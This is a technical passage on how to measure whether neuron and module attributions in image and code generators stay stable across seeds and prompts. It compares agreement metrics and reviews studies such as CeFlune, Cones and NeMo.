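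Generated images can often fail to match their prompts. *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four of some object, 480 times with each of five seeds. The share of correct images ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% across seeds. Newer models may fail less often, but *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) still describes some starting noises that match a prompt easily and others that drift away from it even when the generator weights the prompt heavily.

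Deleting failed images changes the population being studied. In the test of five seeds, keeping only correct images would leave about 197 from the best seed and 136 from the worst. Li, Le and colleagues also found that correct and incorrect images tended to differ in layout, so the remaining images would over-represent certain layouts. Regenerating until an image succeeds keeps the numbers equal but leaves different prompts with different seeds. It is better to keep every image, record whether the concept is present, and report results both for all images and for the successful ones. The failed images are also a useful comparison, because a neuron that scores just as high without a parachute in the picture may be responding to the word in the prompt.

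Automatic checks add their own errors. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), two automatic methods judged whether an image followed its prompt, and they agreed with people 57.7% and 67.4% of the time. The checker in *GenOlympiad* (2026) agreed with people on 348 of 365 pass/fail questions, or 95.3%, though the two studies used different images and questions. Agreement also depended on how researchers asked the question. On 117 of the *GenOlympiad* questions, it was 68.4% when they put the question directly to a vision-language model and 91.5% when the model had to base its answer on specific evidence in the image.

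Even the same checker can give different results on a second run. In *KnowVis* (2026), the checker's agreement with people fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when it was rerun with the same settings. These figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Researchers should therefore save the checker's answers. These benchmarks test difficult requests, and a plain parachute is probably easier to recognise. For a hundred images, people can do all the checking. *NegT2IBench* (2026) collected three sets of labels for each of 600 images, with one yes/no question per object, and used the majority answer.

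Judging whether a concept is present in an image is harder when the concept is a combination of others. In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to judge images that blended two concepts, and found that the seed and the order of the two prompts both influenced the result.

A concept can also bring others with it. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, generate K images for each of N prompts and use an object detector to list everything in them. The frequency of a concept c is then

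P(c) = (number of images that contain c) / (N × K)

For the prompt "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained a wheelchair. An attribution based on those images could identify the same neurons under every seed, but those neurons could all respond to wheelchairs rather than disability. Rewording a prompt can change what appears alongside the concept. When the prompts described a person jogging, about 60% of the images showed a woman, but when they described a person running, about 80% showed a man. Both results come from a 2024 study of an older model, so the frequencies need measuring again for any other generator.

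### Where to read the score

Each neuron has many activations per sample, and comparing the wrong ones can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 at the word "for" and 0 everywhere else. If "for" is the third token of one prompt and the fourth of another, reading the third token of both gives 5 and 0. Averaging over all tokens avoids this mistake, but the average depends on prompt length. It is 0.5 for a prompt of 10 tokens and 0.1 for a prompt of 50. The maximum is 5 in both cases, but if the neuron also responds to other words, the maximum may come from one of those instead.

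Wilam reads each construct at its first token, which he locates with a parser. That token can still differ between prompts. For example, a "for" at the start of a line and an indented "for" are separate entries in OpenCoder's vocabulary, and their input vectors are about as unrelated as those of two random tokens. He therefore accepts a construct only if the same token appears at the reading position in at least 80% of its prompts. Of 188 constructs, 19 failed this test.

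The baseline also has to match the position. Wilam compares each activation with the neuron's usual behaviour for that type of token in that fifth of the prompt. When he added code before the loop, "for" often moved into a later fifth and got a different baseline. About 49% of the loop's neurons then appeared sensitive to length, compared with 31% under the original baseline, so more than a third of the apparent sensitivity came from the change of baseline.

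In images, a fixed position may show the parachute under one seed and empty sky under another, which would inflate the seed effect. Averaging over the whole image solves this but makes the score depend on the object's size. A neuron that outputs 5 inside the parachute and 0 outside it averages 0.5 if the parachute fills a tenth of the picture and 1.5 if it fills three tenths. Averaging only inside an outline of the object avoids both problems if the outline is accurate.

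Researchers should match generation steps by the amount of noise left in the image, because step 10 is a fifth of the way through a run of 50 steps but two fifths of the way through a run of 25. An average over the whole run needs no matching, but it can hide a change in timing, since a neuron that is active early under one seed and late under another may have the same average. Storing the scores for several noise levels lets researchers check both the average and the timing.

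### Saving what the model produced

The same prompt and settings may not reproduce a sample in other software, as with the Gemma loops that disappeared in a second library. Researchers should save the generated text as token IDs, because retokenizing the text can give different tokens. Running the model once over the saved tokens then recovers all the activations, apart from rounding differences, because in a standard text generator the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Scoring the same saved text twice shows how large the rounding differences are.

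For images, the equivalent is to save the starting noise itself, along with any noise added later and the sampler's settings. Saving only a seed may not be enough. Wilam compared OpenCoder with an untrained copy whose random weights came from a seed, but he did not record which library version he used. Other versions produce different weights from that seed, so nobody can rebuild the exact model, although the measurements survive.

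### Templates, corpus samples and declared distributions

Researchers usually write their prompts from a template or take a corpus sample, a set of real passages that contain the concept. Wilam instead proposes a declared distribution, a written list of everything that may vary around the concept and how often each value should occur. The table is adapted from his comparison.

| | Template | Corpus sample | Declared distribution |
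|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | fixed | present, in whatever form the text has | fixed |
| Names and values | fixed by the template | uncontrolled | drawn at measured rates and recorded |
| Length and surrounding content | fixed | uncontrolled | drawn at measured rates and recorded |
| The same word in another role | rarely included | uncontrolled | in a separate comparison set |
| A repeated draw | the same prompts | another sample | new prompts from the same list |
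| What can stay hidden | dependence on the chosen wording | the cause of a change; overlap with training data | anything missing from the list |

A template can give very stable results simply because it allows little to vary. A corpus sample is more realistic, but if two samples give different neurons, the researcher can't easily tell whether length, topic or something else caused the difference.

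For Python, Wilam measured the rates in 253,398 files. Each construct has eight basic forms, which he calls cores. Each core appears with five vocabularies, at three places in the program and with three amounts of surrounding code. He draws every combination twice, which gives 8 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 720 prompts per construct. Because he records every choice, he can later reweight the prompts to recalculate the result for another mixture without rerunning the model, as long as he has kept the activations for the groups involved.

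He then draws a second set of 720 prompts with the same cores but new surroundings. The difference between the two sets measures only the effect of the surroundings, so he bootstraps over the cores to measure their effect. Eight cores is a small number for a bootstrap, but confidence intervals based only on the two sets would be too narrow. The median construct needed 56 prompts to come close to its result on all 720, but those prompts came from the same eight cores.

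Prompts generated from a declared distribution can also fail to match what was declared. Wilam meant the prompts with and without a construct to contain similar companion code, with no companion's frequency differing by more than 15 percentage points. All eight compound statements he checked, including the for loop, exceeded that limit. He also did not test whether his generated prompts give the same neurons as real code. A declared distribution still has an advantage over a template or corpus sample, because other people can see and measure such problems.

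### Ten prompts by ten seeds

Suppose a researcher wants to know how stable the neurons for "parachute" are in an image generator. She lists the settings, weather, viewpoints, artistic styles and sentence forms the prompts may have, and draws ten prompts from the list. For each prompt, she writes a matching one without the parachute. She then generates images from both prompts in each pair with the same ten seeds, which gives 200 images and, for each neuron, 100 differences in activation. With 50 steps per image, this takes at least 10,000 passes through the network. She saves the starting noise and the scores at several noise levels, and three people check every image for a parachute.

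For each neuron, the scores form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each seed. Let V be the variance of the ten row averages. What remains of each score after subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average is the residual. The sum of the squared residuals divided by 81 (9 × 9) estimates σ²(rest). The prompt variance is then

σ²(prompt) ≈ V − σ²(rest)/10

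The same calculation with the column averages gives the seed variance. If she includes only the successful images, the table has gaps, and she needs to fit a mixed-effects model, as Messing does, instead of using these formulas.

The 100 runs can show whether a neuron's score depends more on the prompt or on the seed, and whether one unusual prompt causes most of the variation. They can't measure either effect precisely with only ten prompts and ten seeds. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between prompt averages runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. Among 100,000 neurons, about 5,000 would have true variances outside their intervals by chance, so conclusions about a typical neuron are much safer than those about a particular one.

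With one run per combination, the researcher also can't separate the interaction between prompt and seed from differences between identical runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) describes the same limit in tests of language models, where a single run per question and wording gives only an upper bound on the effect of wording. Repeating ten of the 100 combinations would show whether identical runs differ enough to matter. If the runs reuse saved noise and the sampler adds none of its own, the differences should be close to rounding error.

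The result applies only to the kinds of prompt on her list. If every prompt describes a person hanging from a parachute, and the partner prompts leave out both the person and the parachute, a neuron that responds to hanging people could score high in all 100 runs and be mistaken for a parachute neuron. More seeds or more prompts from the same list would not reveal the mistake, but a few pictures of an empty parachute lying on the ground might.

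## Measuring agreement between samples

Suppose the researcher studying parachutes scores N = 10,240 neurons on two images and lists the k = 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image. The two lists share r = 10 neurons.

The simplest measure is the overlap, o = r/k, which is 0.10 here. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear on either list:

J = r / (2k − r) = 10/190 = 0.053

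For lists of equal length, two formulas convert one measure into the other:

J = o / (2 − o)  and  o = 2J / (1 + J)

The Jaccard index is lower than the overlap, except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. An overlap of 0.50 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.33, and an overlap of 0.89 to a Jaccard index of about 0.80. Two papers can therefore report quite different numbers for the same agreement.

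Some methods select by a threshold instead of a fixed k, so their lists can differ in length. For example, Li and colleagues select every module whose average response over the generation steps does not correlate significantly with its response to an empty prompt. The Jaccard index of two lists cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. If a list of 100 neurons contains every neuron in a list of 50, the index is only 0.5, so studies should report both lengths with the index.

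### Agreement by chance

Two lists of k neurons chosen at random from N share k²/N neurons on average. In the example, that is 10,000/10,240, or about one neuron. The observed overlap of ten is low, but it is about ten times the chance level, and fewer than one in ten million pairs of random lists would share ten or more neurons.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), built this correction into a single number. Feature selection means choosing which measurements in a dataset a classifier should use, and repeated runs can choose different ones, just as repeated samples can give different neurons. Her index subtracts the chance level from both the observed and the maximum number of shared items:

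K = (r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N) = (rN − k²) / (k(N − k))

It equals 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for unrelated ones. In the example it is 0.091, close to the overlap, because short lists share few entries by chance. The correction matters a great deal for longer lists. In the table, the overlap stays at 0.10 and only the length of the lists changes.

| k | Shared neurons | Expected by chance | Overlap | Kuncheva index |
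|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 97.7 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 390.6 | 0.10 | −0.118 |

The formula for chance assumes that every neuron is equally likely to appear on a list. This is often wrong, because some neurons score highly for almost any input. If only 1,000 of the 10,240 neurons ever score highly, two random lists of 100 from that group share ten neurons on average, the same number as in the example.

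Wilam's measurements show how large this effect can be. He listed the top 5% of neurons for each Python construct from two sets of prompts, so random lists would overlap by 0.05. In a network with random weights, the two lists overlapped by about 0.28. The prompts and architecture alone produced more than five times the chance overlap. An untrained copy of the model, or the list for an unrelated concept in the same model, is therefore a better baseline than the formula.

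Repeating the same measurement with newly drawn prompts gives an upper reference point for overlap. In the trained model, Wilam's two lists for the "for" loop, each from a different draw of prompts, overlapped by 0.872. The lists for "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension overlapped by only 0.250 to 0.266, which is about five times the chance level but less than a third of the overlap between the two loop lists.

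### How often each neuron makes the list

With more than two samples, a researcher can average any of these measures over all pairs. She can also compute each neuron's selection frequency, pᵢ = mᵢ/M, where mᵢ is the number of the M lists that include neuron i.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, turn these frequencies into an index. They treat each neuron's presence on a list as a 0 or a 1 and calculate its variance across the samples:

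sᵢ² = M/(M − 1) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance is zero for a neuron that is on every list or on none, and highest for one that is on half of them. The index compares the average variance with the average for random lists:

Φ = 1 − [(1/N) Σ sᵢ²] / [(k̄/N)(1 − k̄/N)]

Here k̄ is the average length of the lists. In the example, ten neurons have a frequency of 1 and 180 have a frequency of 0.5. The variances add up to 90, and Φ is 0.091, the same as Kuncheva's index. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the two measures are always equal when the lists have equal length. Φ also works for lists of unequal length, and it doesn't require comparing every pair of lists, which would take 4,950 comparisons for 100 samples.

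They also derive a confidence interval for Φ. In simulations with 100 features and 100 lists, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. The derivation assumes independent lists, but the 100 lists from ten prompts and ten seeds are not independent, so the interval would usually be too narrow for them.

The frequencies can distinguish cases that have about the same average overlap. If nine neurons are on every list and random neurons fill the other 91 places, two lists share 9.8 neurons on average. If each list is instead a random selection of 100 from the same group of 1,000 neurons, two lists share ten on average. The overlap is about 0.10 in both cases, but only the first has neurons that a researcher could name with confidence.

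A few samples give only a rough estimate of how often a neuron appears. If a neuron is on eight lists out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is 44% to 97%. Among many neurons, some will also recur by chance. With 100 random lists, about 30 of the 10,240 neurons would appear on five or more.

Neurons that respond in nearly the same way lower all these measures, because one may be listed for the first image and another for the second. Nogueira and colleagues describe this problem for correlated features. They tested it on artificial data in which 50 of 100 features were relevant and strongly correlated. Two settings of one regression method both misclassified 14% of cases, yet Φ was 0.34 for one setting and 0.98 for the other. Two lists that share few neurons could likewise have much the same effect on the output, but only an ablation can establish whether they do.

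### The top neuron in each sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) used one-neuron lists to find out whether the same neurons matter from one sentence to the next. Their model reconstructs speech from electrodes inside a person's brain. The participant spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently and imagined saying them.

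For each sentence, the researchers ran the model on one recording, such as the mimed one, and replaced a single neuron's activations with its activations from another recording, such as the spoken one. They then measured how much closer the output came to the real speech. They repeated this for every neuron in a layer, and the neuron that gave the largest improvement was the "winner" for that sentence. In the figures below, a neuron is one output of a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next, not an MLP neuron.

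They describe the winners by the number of distinct neurons, the share of sentences that the most frequent winner or the five most frequent winners account for, and the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of sentences for which neuron i wins. The entropy H is 0 if the same neuron always wins, and 2^H is the number of equally frequent winners that would produce the same entropy. The table shows the most and least consistent results for the recurrent layer, each from 200 sentences.

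| Activations moved | Distinct winners | Top winner's share | Top five's share | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spoken into mimed | 69 | 9% | 35% | 5.35 | 41 |
| mimed into imagined | 129 | 4% | 14.5% | 6.73 | 106 |

The layer has 256 units in each direction, or 512 outputs. If all were equally likely to win, 200 sentences would have about 166 distinct winners. Both results are below that, so some neurons recur, but even in the more consistent case the five most frequent winners account for only 35% of the sentences.

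Comparing only the winners exaggerates small differences, because a neuron that comes a close second on every sentence never appears in the results. Maghsoudi and Mishra found that no single neuron changed the output much, so many wins may have been narrow. The number of distinct winners also rises with the number of sentences, so it is unsuitable for comparing studies of different sizes. For the model's convolutional layer, the paper reports 96 to 120 distinct winners but only 64 channels. These figures can't both be right, so they are best left out of any comparison.

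### Comparing all the scores

Rank correlation avoids choosing a list at all. Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's ranks in the two samples. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho* (2017), show what its average over many pairs of samples measures. It is 1 minus the average variance of a neuron's rank, divided by (N² − 1)/12. Random rankings give 0 on average, so the coefficient needs no further correction for chance.

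This average weights every neuron equally. In the example, the top 100 neurons are 1% of the total, and thousands of neurons with scores near zero determine most of the result. The table shows three ways the second image's ranking might differ from the first image's.

| Change in the ranking | Overlap of the top 100 | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ranks 11–100 change places with ranks 101–190 | 0.10 | above 0.9999 |
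| ranks 11–100 change places with the bottom 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| the top 100 keep their places and the rest fall into random order | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation across all neurons can be high even when two samples have almost entirely different lists of top-ranked neurons, and even when the neurons that left the list fell to the bottom of the ranking. A low correlation may only mean that neurons with no role in the concept change order from sample to sample.

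Restricting the comparison to neurons on either list creates a different problem, because most of them are included for scoring highly on one image and so tend to rank lower on the other. In the first row, the coefficient for these 190 neurons is −0.28. To avoid this bias, the researcher can choose the neurons using a third image and compare their ranks in the first two.

Averaging ranks over several samples can also make stability look better than it is. If single rankings have a stability of Φ, Nogueira and colleagues calculate the stability of the mean of K independent rankings as

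Ψ = 1 − (1 − Φ)/K

For ten completely random rankings, Φ is 0 but Ψ is 0.9. The mean ranks all fall near the middle, so they barely vary, but their order is still random. A researcher should measure the stability of an averaged list by comparing several such lists, each made from a separate batch of samples.

The cosine between two lists of scores, s and t, gives large scores more weight:

cos = Σ sᵢtᵢ / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

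where ‖s‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the scores. Neurons near zero add little individually, but a single extreme neuron can dominate. If one neuron scores 100 on both images and the other 10,239 scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the cosine is still about 0.49. A shared offset has a similar effect. If every neuron's score is 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cosine is about 0.8, although the two images have no pattern of high and low scores in common. Subtracting the average score of all neurons from each image's scores first removes the offset.

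Wilam reports a median cosine of 0.986 between his two sets of prompts in the trained model. The untrained networks gave about 0.71, which on its own might have looked like fairly good agreement.

The coefficient of variation measures how much a single neuron's score varies across samples. It is the standard deviation of the score divided by the absolute value of its mean, σᵢ/|μᵢ|. Researchers can use it to choose how many samples to average, because the standard error of an average over n independent samples, as a share of the mean, is the coefficient divided by √n. Reducing this error to 10% takes 25 samples for a neuron with a coefficient of 0.5 and 100 for one with a coefficient of 1. Méloux and colleagues found that the connections in their circuits had coefficients of about 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with attribution patching.

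The coefficient depends on the scoring method as well as the neuron. In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, B's coefficient is 0 under activation contrast and 0.94 under gradient times activation. The coefficient also grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. It doesn't measure how close a neuron's score is to the scores of other neurons, so a neuron with a very steady score can still drop off the list if others score close to it.

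### Cut-offs and short lists

In a top-100 list, a neuron that slips from rank 100 to rank 101 counts as lost, just like one that falls to the bottom of the ranking. Agreement can also change sharply with the list length, k. In Kuncheva's example of two orderings of ten features, her index is 0.52 for the first three features, 0.17 for the first four and 0.60 for the first five. Reporting only one of these values could make the same pair of orderings look stable or unstable. It is safer to report the index for several list lengths, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400, chosen before looking at the results.

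Another option is to weight neurons by their scores. For scores that are never negative, a weighted Jaccard index is

J_w = Σ min(sᵢ, tᵢ) / Σ max(sᵢ, tᵢ)

Suppose the ten shared neurons score 10 on both images, while each of the other 180 is on only one image's list, scoring 1 on that image and 0 on the other. The weighted index is 100/280, or 0.36, compared with an ordinary Jaccard index of 0.053. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable set of important connections when the less important ones vary. But a weighted index has the same weakness as the cosine, since one neuron with a very high score can produce most of the agreement.

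The Jaccard index can take only a few values when the lists are very short. With three neurons on each list, it can be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. If two identical lists have fewer than ten neurons each, replacing one neuron on one of them lowers the index from 1 to 0.8 or less. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, a circuit of three connections shared two with a circuit of six, giving an index of 0.286. One fewer shared connection would have given 0.125, and one more 0.5, the maximum for circuits of those sizes.

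### Keeping the two sides separate

Comparing each image's top neurons with a reference list made from the average scores of all the images inflates the agreement, because each image contributes to the average. If the scores of ten images were independent, normally distributed noise, each image's top 100 neurons would include about six of the top 100 by average score, compared with one for unrelated lists. With two images, the number would be about 27.

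Leaving an image out of the average it is compared with removes this effect. So does splitting the images into halves and comparing a list made from each. Two lists made from 50 images each usually agree less than two made from 100 each, so comparing halves tends to understate the stability of a list made from all the images.

The halves also need to be separate on every factor that varies. In the design with ten prompts and ten seeds, a split by prompt leaves the same seeds on both sides, so any effect of those seeds raises the agreement. The researcher could instead compare prompts 1–5 with seeds 1–5 against prompts 6–10 with seeds 6–10. Each side then has only 25 images, but she can repeat the comparison with other divisions and average the results.

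Wilam ran into this problem because his two sets of prompts use the same eight cores. When he used the difference between the sets to correct his agreement figures, about 150 of 188 came out above 1, the highest possible value.

### How much agreement is enough

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They call this guideline preliminary and say that principled thresholds need wider discussion. They do not base the 0.8 figure on a test of what goes wrong below it, and their own bootstrap average is much lower, at 0.561.

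For lists of 100 neurons, the guideline requires about 89 in common. Other scales are more lenient. Nogueira and colleagues use one from research on agreement between human raters, in which values of Φ below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. Two lists of 100 from the 10,240 neurons that share 76 would have a Φ of 0.76, which is excellent on this scale, but their Jaccard index of 0.61 would fail the guideline. Ten shared neurons would be poor by either standard.

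A threshold can also be chosen based on how the list will be used. Kuncheva ran feature selection ten times on each of ten datasets and tested two ways of choosing the final features. Combining the ten runs generally gave a more accurate classifier when her index was at least 0.5, and using the best single run did when it was lower. The pattern held for eight of the ten datasets, and she describes the experiment as exploratory. The right value for neurons may not be 0.5, but a similar test could find the level of agreement below which ablating the neurons listed from new samples no longer has the same effect on the output.

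The mean pairwise Jaccard index can exceed 0.8 even when some samples give completely different lists. If 90 of 100 lists are identical and the other ten share nothing with them or with each other, the mean is 0.81. Those ten lists may come from one kind of image that is absent from the other 90 samples, so the distribution of the pairwise values matters as well as their mean. Méloux and colleagues found that for GPT-2 this distribution sometimes had more than one peak.

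The guideline also doesn't correct for chance. Two random lists that each contain 89% of all the neurons have a Jaccard index of about 0.8. More bootstrap samples make the mean more precise but add no new data. If the original dataset has ten prompts, 1,000 bootstrap samples will draw only on those ten prompts.

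## What repeated samples show in image generators

Li and colleagues directly tested how a list of units in an image generator changes with the number of seeds. Their method, CeFlune, searches Stable Diffusion 1.4 for whole linear modules that respond to a concept, and they repeated the search for "parachute" with different numbers of seeds. The other image studies below score attention outputs or individual weights. None of these studies measures how a ranking of MLP neurons changes from seed to seed, so their evidence on that question is indirect.

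### How CeFlune selects a module

CeFlune runs the model twice from each seed, once with the prompt "parachute" and once with empty text. At every generation step, it reduces the numbers h that enter or leave a module to a single value:

ψ(h) = (share of non-zero entries) × Σ|hₙ| / ‖h‖₂

The module's response is ψ for its output minus ψ for its input. ψ measures how evenly the activity is spread, regardless of its strength. If a module outputs 100 equal numbers, ψ is 10 whether each is 1 or 1,000. If one number is far larger than the other 99, ψ is close to 1. Doubling all of a module's outputs for parachutes would therefore not change ψ.

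A module's responses at successive generation steps form a trajectory. CeFlune averages these trajectories over 60 seeds, separately for "parachute" and for empty text, and uses Spearman's coefficient to test whether the two averages rise and fall together across steps. It selects the module if the correlation is not significant (p ≥ 0.05), which for 50 steps means a coefficient between about −0.28 and 0.28. CeFlune selected six of the model's 264 modules for "parachute".

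This rule leaves out some modules that clearly react to the prompt. If "parachute" raises a module's response by the same amount at every step, the two trajectories correlate perfectly, so the rule leaves the module out. If the prompt inverts the trajectory, the correlation is strongly negative, and CeFlune includes such modules only when fewer than two others qualify. The ordinary significance test also treats the steps as independent, although each step starts from the result of the one before. This makes correlations look more significant than they are, so a test that corrected for this dependence would probably select more than six modules.

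### From one seed to sixty

To measure stability, Li and colleagues put the same 60 seeds in three different orders. They ran the selection on the first seeds in each order and compared the result with the selection from all 60. The last column is calculated from the design, as explained below.

| Seeds averaged | Mean Jaccard index with the 60-seed selection | Correlation of seed noise with the 60-seed average |
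|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.448 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.746 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.833 | 0.91 |

Neither one seed nor 20 seeds are enough to reproduce the 60-seed selection. At 50 seeds, the index ranged from 0.667 to 1 across the three orders, so the third value must also have been 0.833. The reference has six modules, so 0.833 means the selection contained five of them and nothing else, while 0.667 means it contained either four of them and nothing else or all six plus three more. The last ten seeds therefore changed the selection in two of the three orders.

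The mean at 50 seeds is above the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for circuits, but the comparison is too favourable to judge by that guideline because the 60-seed reference includes every seed being tested. If each seed shifts the trajectory independently, the seed noise in an average over n seeds correlates at √(n/60) with the noise in the 60-seed average. The index is 1 at 60 seeds by construction, and even a method that picked up only seed noise would approach 1 as n increased.

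Any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 60 seeds share at least 40, so the three orders are not independent repetitions either. To test the 60-seed selection without shared data, the researchers would need 60 new seeds. Running them with two prompts and 50 steps would take about 6,000 more passes through the network, or twice as many if the sampler also runs an empty prompt at each step to strengthen the effect of the text.

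The experiment covers one concept, using a one-word prompt. It doesn't show what would happen with a phrase such as "a skydiver under a red parachute" or with a concept that the model draws in more varied ways.

### Noise can put a module on the list

Most attribution methods select units with high scores, and noise changes which units those are. CeFlune selects modules for a lack of correlation, and noise can cause this too. Suppose the true trajectories for "parachute" and empty text have a correlation of ρ. Let S be the variance of each true trajectory across steps and σ² the variance of the deviations that one seed adds. If the deviations are independent, the correlation between averages over n seeds is roughly

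ρ × S / (S + σ²/n)

With ρ = 0.9, S = 1 and σ² = 4, the correlation is 0.18 for one seed, and CeFlune would probably select the module. With 20 seeds, the correlation is 0.75, and CeFlune would not select it. More seeds would then shorten the list by removing modules that never responded specifically to the concept. In practice, the deviations are unlikely to be fully independent, because both prompts use the same starting noise. Shared deviations raise the correlation and make selection less likely.

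The index of 0.198 at one seed could have either of two explanations, because Li and colleagues don't report the lengths of the lists. A list of 30 modules that includes all six from the reference has an index of 0.2, which would mean that using one seed selects too many modules. A list of six that includes only two of the reference modules also has an index of 0.2, which would suggest that different images really involve different modules.

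Each seed is used with both prompts, so the same data would support a better selection rule. For each module and step, a researcher could subtract the response to empty text from the response to "parachute" and compare the mean difference with its spread over the 60 seeds. Noise would then make a module harder to select.

Some of the 60 images may also lack a parachute. For a separate evaluation, Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which a classifier had recognised the concept in all five images, each generated from a different seed. The classifier then found no parachute in 23.5% of new images generated from these prompts. Five successes are therefore weak evidence that a prompt works under most seeds, although the classifier may have missed some parachutes. The localization averages over all its seeds, whether or not the images show a parachute.

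### Different concepts share modules

Li and colleagues also ran the localization for 40 concepts from seven categories. The modules selected for different buildings were relatively similar, but some pairs of concepts from different categories also overlapped, with Jaccard indices of up to 0.71. Two lists of six modules that share five have an index of 5/7, or about 0.71.

That is close to the 0.746 between the parachute selections from 30 seeds and from all 60. The highest value among 780 pairs is necessarily extreme, and shared noise could have raised it further if all 40 searches used the same seeds. Still, a selection can be fairly stable across seeds without being specific to its concept.

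The comparison with empty text makes such overlap likely. Replacing empty text with "parachute" gives the model an object to draw, so a module that responds to any named object could be selected for many of the 40 concepts under every seed. A second comparison with "kite" or "umbrella" would help separate these general responses from those specific to parachutes. Li and colleagues conclude that zeroing shared modules could damage several concepts at once, so they retrain the selected modules instead. Retraining these modules worked better than retraining random ones.

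### Many steps from a few photographs

Liu and colleagues describe the selection of weights in *Cones* as "cautious and robust" because of how the method moves each weight towards zero. It takes shorter steps where the product of the weight and its gradient is close to zero, so many of its K points fall there. Those points add little to the sum that has to exceed the threshold, so weights with an ambiguous effect tend not to be selected.

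This is easier to see in the faster version, which learns a multiplier for each weight. The multipliers start at 1, and the method selects the weights whose multipliers end below a cut-off. If a weight's gradient keeps changing direction, its multiplier goes up and down and ends near 1. This filters out some noise, but a few large gradients can still push such a weight's multiplier below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues argue that the procedure is robust because of its design, but they do not test this by rerunning the search, for example with other photographs of the same cat.

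The closest they came to repeating a search was with two subjects, a cat and a wooden pot. They combined the weights from separate searches for each subject and compared them with the weights from a joint search for both. In the layer they examined, the two selections shared 53.27% of their weights. For lists of equal length, if this figure is a Jaccard index, the overlap would be about 0.70, and if it is an overlap, the Jaccard index would be about 0.36. Either way, a large part of the selection changed although the subjects stayed the same. However, the joint search minimised a different loss, so the change may come from the loss, random noise or both. Running the joint search twice would have measured the effect of noise alone.

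The weights for the cat and the pot overlapped by only 2.42% in that layer, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the model keeps the subjects apart. A search for one subject selected 1.32% of the attention weights on average. If the layer is typical, two random selections of that size would share about 0.7% of their combined weights, so the observed overlap is low but more than three times the chance level.

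*Cones* does use many seeds to evaluate its edited models. For the numerical comparison, Liu and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts per group of subjects. For one visual comparison, they generated 20 images per method from different seeds and showed the best two. These images test what one fixed list of weights does under different seeds. Another test varied the size of the edit and found similar results whether the selected weights were finely adjusted or set to zero. Neither test shows whether repeating the search would find the same weights.

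### When the seed hardly matters

Memorized images are a useful contrast because the output can stay nearly the same from seed to seed. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues studied 500 prompts from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that make the model copy a training image. Some prompts give an exact copy (verbatim memorization), while others reproduce a fixed layout with varying details, such as the same phone case with different patterns (template memorization). Across ten images per prompt, the median similarity was 0.99 for verbatim prompts and 0.17 for template prompts, where 1 means identical.

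A "neuron" in this study is one output of a value layer, which is the part of a cross-attention layer that passes information from the prompt to the image. NeMo first compares each neuron's activation for the memorized prompt with its usual activation for ordinary prompts. It switches off the most unusual neurons, then gradually more, until the copying stops. It then tries switching them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps in its set only those that must stay off to prevent the copying.

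To detect copying, NeMo runs one generation step from each of ten seeds. It subtracts the starting noise from the model's first prediction and compares the results across seeds. If any two results are too similar, it treats the image as still memorized. It ignores seeds whose result resembles no other, so its list of neurons applies only to seeds that produce copying.

The stability here comes partly from where the neurons are. A value layer multiplies the encoded prompt by a fixed matrix and receives no input from the image. For a given prompt, its activations should therefore be the same under every seed and at every step, apart from rounding. The seed can affect when to stop and which neurons to discard, but it can't change the initial ranking by unusual activation. MLP neurons process the changing image, so this result doesn't apply to them.

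Although the images barely changed, the number of neurons on the list depended heavily on the settings:

| Setting | Median neurons, verbatim | Median neurons, template |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 21 |
| Prompt strengthened during the search, as in normal generation | 3 | 6 |
| Stricter requirement for "no longer copied" | 6 | 30 |
| Looser requirement | 3 | 7 |
| No second stage | 26.5 | 674.5 |

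For verbatim prompts, switching off the neurons from any of these lists lowered the similarity between images to 0.15 or 0.16, even though the lists had quite different lengths. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured this with seeds other than the ten used in the search, so the effect was not limited to those ten. Switching off random neurons from the same layers left the similarity at 0.99.

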